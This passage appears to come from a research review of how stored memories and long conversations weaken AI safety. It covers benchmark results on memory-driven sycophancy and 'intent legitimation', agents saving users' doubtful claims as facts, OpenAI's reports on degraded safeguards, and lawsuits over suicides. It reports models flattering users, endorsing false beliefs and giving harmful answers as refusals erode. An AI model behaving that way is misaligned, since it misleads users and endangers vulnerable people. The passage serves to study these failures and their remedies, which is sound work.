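Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe how current products do this. ChatGPT may write memories after each turn, and Claude at the end of a session. The store is a list of short statements in plain text. In the simplest design, which many products seem to use, the software puts the whole list in the system prompt, the block at the start of the input where developers also place their instructions. In the notation used earlier for retrieval, the memories M take the place of the documents:

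r = G(i + M + q)

Other designs first retrieve the memories that best match the query and insert only those.

Outsiders know little about the details of commercial memory systems. Pulipaka and colleagues relied partly on system prompts that users had extracted from commercial products. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that researchers cannot study commercial memory directly because developers do not offer it through their APIs.

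A memory describes the person asking, unlike a retrieved document, so it can change what a request appears to mean. It also persists, so one misleading line can affect many later sessions. The user may not know that the line exists or that it influenced an answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that products display the user's profile and mark the details used in each answer.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

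*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary memories make models more likely to answer harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, gives each of ten personas a history of everyday conversations about work, hobbies and plans. Five memory frameworks (LD-Agent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored selected information from these conversations and retrieved three memories for each request.

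The requests came from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and privacy. A classifier labeled an answer unsafe if the answer accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone cause harm. For the comparison without memory, the team used the same prompt template and left out the user information. This design isolates the effect of the added text better than most comparisons of RAG with a bare model, which also change the instruction.

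| Model | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory, range across frameworks | Increase in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10.0–14.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 3.7–6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8.1–13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5.3–13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12.4–21.9 |

The unsafe response rate rose in 185 of the 200 combinations of model, framework and category. Of the 15 exceptions, 11 were in privacy and four were in abuse, and those four all involved GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-lowest rate without memory but the highest with it, so testing without memory would be a poor way to choose among these models for a personalized product.

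Guo and colleagues conclude that detailed memories weaken safety more than abstract ones. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, had the lowest unsafe response rate with four of the five models. But A-Mem had the lowest rate with GPT-4o, even though it keeps detailed records of events.

For example, suppose a user asks for a message telling her landlord that a leak ruined her sofa, but admits that the sofa was already broken. Without memory, the model declines and offers to help her ask for more time to pay the rent. If the memory store contains the line "User lost her job in May and is behind on rent," the model may write the message because the line supplies a sympathetic reason for the request, even though the claim is still false and the line gives the model no new ability. Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation.

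A memory can also change the right answer. If the user had simply asked for a message about a leak, a stored note about a leak in April would be a good reason to help her. The neutral-channel assumption therefore applies less well to memory than to encyclopedia articles. PS-Bench largely avoids this problem by using requests that are harmful no matter who makes them.

To find out which memories matter, the team added conversations on one of five themes: irritability, depression, disease, financial strain or loneliness. In GPT-4o with LD-Agent, unsafe answers increased mainly when the theme matched the category of the request. In other categories, the rate stayed about the same or fell. This pattern, which is similar to the one for on-topic and unrelated documents, makes the amount of text an unlikely explanation for the increase. However, each theme involved only two personas.

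The team also reworded harmful requests to fit each persona's life, producing 1,986 single-sentence requests. Without memory, these drew unsafe answers about as often as the ordinary requests did. With memory, Qwen3-235B's rate of unsafe answers rose well above its rate for ordinary requests. The increase was largest for Deborah, a persona who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, whose history was mostly daily routine, had the lowest rate and only a slight increase.

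Guo and colleagues then measured activations in Qwen3-8B along the direction that best separated harmful requests from ordinary ones. Harmful requests without memories were near the harmful end, and adding memories moved them toward the ordinary end. This supports the explanation that supplied text makes a request seem permitted to the model. The probes of research agents were evidence against that explanation, since they still detected harm at the writing step. Part of the shift may be an artifact, because any harmless text could move the input toward harmless examples. Repeating the measurement with unrelated memories would help test this.

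### Agreement with beliefs and expertise held in memory

Memory can also worsen answers to harmless questions. Pulipaka and colleagues created 200 tests of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with a user, such as endorsing a false belief or approving of bad behavior. In these tests, a stored belief or trait might sway an answer that should be objective. Another 200 tests checked whether the model would bring facts from one part of a user's life into its answer to an unrelated question, and 100 checked whether it could use a memory that the question required.

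The team designed the tests to provoke failures. A search program used a model to write pairs of memories and questions, then favored the pairs that most reliably made three target models fail. The team checked the most effective pairs on three other models, added unrelated memories to bring the average to ten memories per test, and had people review every test for realism. Each of 18 models then answered each sycophancy and leakage question three times, and one bad answer in three counted as a failure. The table shows failure rates for seven of the models.

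| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

The median failure rate across all 18 models was 53% for leakage and nearly 98% for sycophancy. These figures do not show how often a typical user receives a bad answer, partly because the tests are unusually hard and partly because of the rule about three answers. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the reported rate is

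1 − (1 − p)³

A reported rate of 53% then corresponds to p ≈ 22%. If the tests vary in difficulty, the average rate for a single answer will be higher than 22%, though it cannot exceed 53%.

Models deferred to different kinds of stored information at similar rates. The average failure rate was 92.4% when a memory stated a belief, 92.0% when the user had claimed expertise, and 94.9% when the question invited the model to affirm something tied to the user's identity. Financial questions had the highest failure rate of any subject, 98.6%, but there were only four of them.

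Two controls show that the memories caused many of these failures. Sycophancy fell substantially when the team removed the memories, and leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when they swapped in memories from other tests. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B leaked little, but they also missed more than half of the memories they needed, so they may have leaked little simply because they made little use of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as rarely as Llama and missed only 2%, which shows that a model can do fairly well at both avoiding leakage and using the memories it needs.

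*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's scores with and without memory. Its 1,700 test items cover unnecessary personal details, repetitive answers and sycophancy. The table gives two of the sycophancy scores, where 100 means complete resistance.

| Model | False facts, no memory | False facts, with memory | One-sided values, no memory | One-sided values, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
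| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 52.1–59.8 | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 40.8–56.9 | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

The ranges cover four ways of supplying memories, each of which lowered both scores in every model. A third sycophancy test used questions about events that were not in the user's history. Even without memory, three of the models often answered as if these invented events had happened, scoring between 26 and 37, and memory lowered their scores further.

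The results for unnecessary personal details need more caution. Models without memory scored nearly 100 on questions unrelated to the user's interests, but they had no personal details to mention, so memory could only lower that score. Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, and that models gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention measures how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input, so this difference may help explain why the models overused memory.

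### Real conversations and the profiles made from them

The tests so far used personas or generated memories. Jain and colleagues instead recruited 38 students, who used a chatbot for their everyday queries over about two weeks. Each student made an average of 90 queries and accumulated an average of 34,416 tokens of conversation. The team also had a model condense each conversation into a memory profile.

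They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points when each student's conversation or profile was added.

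| Model | Without context | With the conversation | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it was based on, so length cannot be the main cause there. However, Jain and colleagues gave the models an instruction to personalize the answer along with the profile, but not with the conversation. They acknowledge that this instruction may matter more than the facts in the profile.

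The GPT-5.1 result shows that memory does not have to increase sycophancy, but it covers only one way of building a profile, and the model's baseline of 41% left plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.2, from the same developer, also had the lowest sycophancy rate in the *PersistBench* tests, though it still failed 59% of them.

Llama 4 Scout's results are less reliable, because it produced nonsense with 38% of the students' conversations and the team excluded those cases. Its agreeableness also rose by 15 points after unrelated conversations that contained no information about the user, compared with 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 mini.

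Jain and colleagues examined political explanations separately, using Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a conversation did not significantly change the ratings by itself, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer those views accurately. A model needs some knowledge of a person's politics to mirror them, although it can agree with the person without knowing much about them.

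### Is it the user's identity or any personal context?

A profile could increase agreement because it describes the user, because it contains personal material of any kind, or because it lengthens the input. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these possibilities in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages aimed at specific personas, each with a claim that a model might be inclined to endorse. Before each message, the model received a profile of the target persona, a conversation with that persona or a different one, a long analytical text, or nothing.

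The matching profile, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different persona, while the analytical text slightly lowered it. Personal context therefore has an effect even when it describes the wrong person, and length does not explain that effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. This stricter definition may be one reason their increase is smaller than most of the increases Jain and colleagues found with profiles. Averaging over more models and leaving out an instruction to personalize could also reduce the figure, but no study has compared these choices directly.

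They also looked for the origins of sycophancy in training data. In three collections of human preferences, people favored the more agreeable response only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often, and in many cases agreement was appropriate. This only weakly supports the common explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward it.

### Advice, moral judgment and debate

The effect of a profile also depends on the model's role in the conversation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short written personas made from randomly chosen traits. The personas supplied information similar to that in a memory profile, though they were not stored memories. A judge compared each answer given with a persona to one given without it.

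| Situation | What the judge compared | Personalized answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgment | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgment | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

A figure of 50% would mean no difference. With a persona, models giving advice were warmer but also more likely to question the user's description of the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Neutral text in place of the persona had no significant effect on debates in the one model tested this way, but basic demographic details were enough to produce the change.

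Kelley and Riedl used moral judgments from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found that a persona did not change how often models blamed the user. Jain and colleagues told models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about using the persona. The difference in results is further evidence that the instruction matters, although random traits may also have given the models less useful information than a real user's profile.

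### Agents that save a user's claim as a fact

Some personal agents now write their own notes, including reusable procedures for future tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents turn a user's doubtful claim into lasting guidance. In one example, a user insists that it is never right to throw belongings away and recommends cataloging everything. The agent records this as a preference. When the user asks in a new session for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent advises the client to catalog every item.

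The team ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After the first conversation, they erased everything except the agent's notes and asked three neutral questions in a new session. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. A model may express the same view without a note, so the difference of 32.5 points is more useful than the 68.1% figure alone.

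Because the agents chose what to save, runs with a saved claim may differ from the others in other ways. When the team compared runs of the same task, the difference was still 28.4 points. When the later questions were about another subject, reliance was also higher with a saved claim (43.4%) than without one (17.8%).

In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes recorded the user's claim as a stable preference, background fact or procedure, giving it more authority than the user had. In 25.0%, the notes no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Such notes contain little to indicate, in a later session, that the claim should be questioned.

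Newer models did much better on these later questions. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. Mao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk increasingly comes from memory, because a saved claim makes failure 2.4 times as likely in the latest models and 1.6 times as likely in their predecessors. But the gap between failure rates with and without a saved claim narrowed slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points. The ratio rose because the newer models failed much less often without a saved claim.

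### Remedies for memory

The simplest remedy is a reminder. Before the model used its memories, Guo and colleagues had the agent identify any that might seem to justify the request and insert a warning against using them that way. They tested this on GPT-4o-mini:

| Framework | Unsafe, memory alone | Unsafe, with reminder | Change in recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | +1.7% |
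| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | −1.9% |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | −18.6% |

The recall score measures how well the agent answers questions about a user's past conversations. Without memory, the unsafe response rate was 23.1%. In two frameworks, the reminder brought the rate below that level, so it must have done more than cancel the effect of memory, probably by making the model more cautious in general. The result therefore supports intent legitimation as the main cause of the original rise less strongly than Guo and colleagues suggest.

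Filtering memories before they reach the model involves a harder trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tried inserting only memories that were similar enough to the question. Their strictest setting reduced average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose the memories, leakage fell to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. Stored opinions that distort an answer are often relevant to the question, so a filter based on relevance will tend to let them through.

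Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the memory instructions over repeated trials. The resulting prompt told models to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. It balanced safety and usefulness better than telling models to ignore memories by default. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in five other methods for filtering or condensing retrieved memories. The methods that reduced overuse most, by up to 20%, also lowered recall by up to 8.5%.

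For agents that write their own notes, asking the agent to correct a note reduced failures more than withdrawing the claim in conversation. Mao and colleagues tested this on MiniMax-M3. Under Hermes-Agent, failures on questions about the same subject fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user withdrew the claim, and to 30.3% when the agent was asked to correct or delete its note. Telling the agent to treat all notes as unverified reduced failures most, to 27.8%, though this could also make it doubt accurate notes.

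A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs and overall failure from 35.3% to 29.3%. Fewer notes alone would not explain a fall that large. Runs without a saved claim failed 30.0% of the time, so if the excess shrank in proportion to the number of notes, the expected rate would be

30.0 + (35.3 − 30.0) × (14.2 / 22.8) ≈ 33.3%

The notes that remained were also less likely to present the claim as settled, which may account for some of the additional improvement.

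### When knowing the user could make an answer safer

Memory can also reveal a danger that a model could not detect from the request alone. Suppose a user asks for ways to get cash quickly before a weekend away. For most people, a list of things to sell would be a reasonable answer. But if the user told the assistant last month that he is trying to stop gambling and that the weekend is at a casino resort, a careful answer would mention the gambling and perhaps suggest support.

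The benchmarks described above do not measure this gain. PS-Bench uses requests that a model should decline for everyone, so knowledge of the user can do little to improve the answer. The tests of needed memories in *PersistBench* score whether a model uses the right facts, not whether those facts make its answer safer. The closest evidence is Kelley and Riedl's finding that advisers with a persona question the user's framing more often. But their personas had randomly chosen traits, and an adviser can question a user's account of a problem without protecting the user.

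There is some evidence that models do not, by default, use what they know about a user to protect that user. With memory, DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe response rate on self-harm requests rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%. On the reworded requests, the bereaved persona had the largest increase. A developer who removed all sensitive memories would avoid some of these failures but lose the information needed for a safer answer in the gambling example.

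To measure the benefit, researchers could use requests that are harmless for most people but risky for someone with a particular vulnerability. They would compare the model's answers when it has no memories, unrelated memories or a memory of the vulnerability, and ask clinicians or other specialists to judge which answers were safer. The test would also need everyday requests from the same users, to check whether the model becomes needlessly cautious.

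## What developers report about deployed systems

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that stored memories sometimes make it more sycophantic. These statements show that the problems occur in a product people use, but not how often they occur. Lawsuits describe individual cases in more detail, though their claims remain allegations. All of this evidence concerns ChatGPT, so it can't show whether other companies' products have the same problems.

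### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

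The training doesn't wear off during a conversation, since only the input changes. OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the failure occurs, how often it occurs or what causes it. Length is one possible cause. Another is that people disclose more as they go on. In the research on persona drift, the content of the latest message seemed to matter more than the number of turns.

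ChatGPT also uses classifiers to block responses that violate the model's safety training, with stricter rules for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI acknowledged that these classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe the content is. Long conversations might weaken the classifiers too, since other guard models caught much less unsafe content in long inputs.

### Memory and the sycophancy rollback

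OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025). Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

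The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had also found cases in which stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Restoring the old model would undo the changes to training but leave the facts already stored about each user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, so the lack of evidence for a broad effect is not very reassuring. Controlled studies have since found that memory increases sycophancy in most models tested.

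OpenAI's other checks missed the problem. Its safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but this model was giving bad answers to people with no harmful aim. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added as a training signal. These ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too agreeable. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

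### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with the version released in August. The company used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and had an automated judge check whether the responses followed OpenAI's guidelines. The company also estimated how much less often ChatGPT gave undesired responses in actual use.

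| Area | August GPT-5, followed guidelines | Updated GPT-5, followed guidelines | Estimated fall in undesired responses in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm is not the rate users encounter. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the estimates of actual use, so a 65% fall could mean a change from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

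Mental health clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o and found that it gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, in a sample of 630. This supports the automated scores, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across the three areas.

For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate set based on real situations and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability." It did not say how many conversations the set contained, how long they were or exactly what "reliability" measured. If the figure refers to single responses and failures are independent, the chance that a conversation with 20 responses contains no failure is only

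0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If the 95% figure refers to whole conversations, about 95% of them contain no failure. The figure is also higher than the 91% for suicide and self-harm conversations in general, which would be surprising if long conversations were harder and the two tests were comparable. OpenAI does report that the updated model's safety holds up better as conversations get longer. That is more relevant evidence of progress, but it comes from OpenAI's own test.

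### Why the rate of failure is hard to estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the October percentage still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. This figure estimates how many people might need a careful response and doesn't measure how many received a bad one.

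To find out, OpenAI first has to identify the relevant conversations, which are rare. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of these messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would flag

450 + 9,995 = 10,445 messages

Only about 4% of the flagged messages would be genuine. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that small differences in measurement can substantially change its figures. Outside researchers can't check the estimates because they don't have access to the conversations.

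### Notes that carry warning signs into later chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes a way to catch risks that emerge only across several messages or conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

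The notes supply context to make answers safer, as in the gambling example, but they currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wants this context to change which requests the model fulfils as well as what information it has, so an earlier warning sign should lead it to decline a request it would otherwise fulfil.

OpenAI reported how much safe responses improved on difficult test cases but did not give the rates before or after. The reported gains still limit what the earlier rates could have been. If the share of safe responses rose by 50% in relative terms, the earlier share can't have been more than

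100% / 1.5 ≈ 66.7%

The table gives the same calculation for each result. If OpenAI meant percentage points instead, the limits would be lower.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 66.7% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86.2% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 71.9% |
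| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 65.8% |

On either reading, the earlier system failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is consistent with the 95% figure from October. The October test contained requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide, which are easier to recognize than the cases in the May tests, where the risk became clear only over time.

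OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as a risk when they have given no reason for concern. Users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats, but those chats would rarely include wrongly flagged users, who are the most likely to notice a difference.

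### Breaks, routing and human review

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders that encourage people to take a break during long sessions. A reminder might end a session sooner, but someone who returns to the same chat will usually continue with the same history. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and by October it was moving some conversations to models it considered safer. The new model presumably still receives the earlier messages, so it has to respond well in spite of them. Neither the August nor the October statement reports separate results for reminders or routing.

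When OpenAI detects that a user is planning to harm someone else, it brings in human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the threat is serious and imminent, the company may contact the police. As of August 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

All these safeguards deal with what users write over time. OpenAI's accounts of them describe no tests with web pages or uploaded files, so they provide no evidence on whether retrieved text weakens ChatGPT's refusals in use.

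### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI published its statement on long conversations the same day.

The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam details about suicide methods and often failed to offer crisis resources. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. According to PPC Land, the parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory collected detailed information about Adam's personality and that memory is one of several features designed to make users dependent.

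In a November 2025 court response, OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product.

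The two sides' counts could all be correct. A mention of suicide may occur in a harmful answer or in advice to call a hotline, and 100 good responses don't cancel out a dangerous one. But if the count of 377 is accurate, OpenAI's systems detected the subject many times, so the response to those signals would be a more important issue than detection.

The complaint also cites the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on safety testing for that launch. According to PPC Land, the complaint says the card shows that GPT-4o passed 100% of self-harm tests with a single prompt but only 73.5% of those with several turns. The gap is consistent with OpenAI's own description of long conversations, but it measures the effect of additional turns only if the requests in both tests were equally difficult. A test based on realistic dialogues may be harder for other reasons.

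### Other claims about memory and long use

Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o gathered intimate data about users' mental states and used it to keep them engaged instead of protecting them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about one user in nearly the same words. The similar wording suggests a general theory about the product, which the plaintiffs would still have to support with each person's records.

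A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes almost the opposite complaint. It claims that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognize the threat, according to Hindustan Times. A product could have both faults if it used personal details to make conversations more engaging but ignored the same details when they signaled danger. The safety summaries address the failure to recognize danger but would do little about the use of personal details to increase engagement.

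The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that about three months of conversations with ChatGPT moved him from Stoic philosophy toward nihilism. They say ChatGPT alerted nobody when he asked, 23 days before his death, about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family also says police investigators named prolonged exposure to personalized AI discussions as a contributing factor, though this is the family's account of the investigation and not a court's finding.

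Transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't show by themselves whether memory or conversation length caused the harmful answers. Investigators could test this by replaying the conversations on the same version of the model with the memories removed or the earlier messages cut. If the harmful answers disappeared, the removed text probably contributed to them. Determining whether those answers contributed to a death would also require evidence about the person's life.

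### Where the cases stand

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the cases. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court.

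Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a related suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge's reason was that the state proceedings might not resolve every issue. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, including separate suits by eight state attorneys general. The states argue, among other things, that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety and that sycophantic models manipulated users and made them dependent. The Habib case is one of four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 1, 2026) described the families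 as still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

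## How far the measurements can be trusted, and how to test a whole system

Nearly all the unsafe response rates and refusal rates in research on supplied context come from automated judges. These judges often disagree about single answers, though they mostly agree on which setting is worse. Most studies tested a model without the search, memory and filters of a finished product. To learn how safe a particular assistant is, a developer has to test the whole assistant, usually with more requests than published benchmarks contain.

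### What a bare-model score can predict

An and colleagues tested eleven models with and without retrieval. The two safety rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the five models that were safest without retrieval, the correlation was only 0.30, partly because three of them had almost the same score before retrieval was added.

Testing a model on its own is therefore more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers without retrieval also drew them with it, so a model that fails the simpler test will probably fail in use too. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model will be safe in use. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own, but about 30 times as often when it retrieved documents from Wikipedia.

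Adding retrieved documents can even change how models rank on safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Phi-4 was the safest of their five models with and without documents, followed by Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but became the least safe when the documents were relevant, whether or not they contained the answer. A company that chose Qwen over Gemma or Ministral for a RAG system because it scored as safer without documents would have chosen the least safe of the five.

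Adversarial tests built on a model without retrieval also transfer poorly to RAG, because the retrieved documents change the exact input the attack was tuned for.

### How often safety judges agree

Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety judges, Llama Guard 3 (Meta), ShieldGemma (Google) and WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI), on all 6,920 of their responses. The judges flagged similar shares as unsafe (14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6%), but often flagged different responses.

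The share of responses on which two judges agree can be misleading. If each judge flagged 10% of responses at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both would call a response safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge flags a response. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

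Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's agreement with the other two was lower, at 0.47 and 0.48. For Llama Guard and WildGuard, chance agreement is

0.141 × 0.196 + 0.859 × 0.804 ≈ 0.718

A kappa of 0.66 then means that they agreed on about

0.718 + 0.66 × (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.904

or 90% of responses. That sounds high, but most of the agreement concerns safe responses. In every 1,000 responses, both judges would flag about 121, and only one of them would flag another 96. They therefore disagreed about 44% of the responses that at least one of them considered unsafe. For the pairs that include ShieldGemma, the same calculation gives about 60%.

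The judges disagree more within single kinds of harm. The table shows the share of responses each judge flagged, averaged over all models and document conditions.

| Kind of request | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
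| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% |

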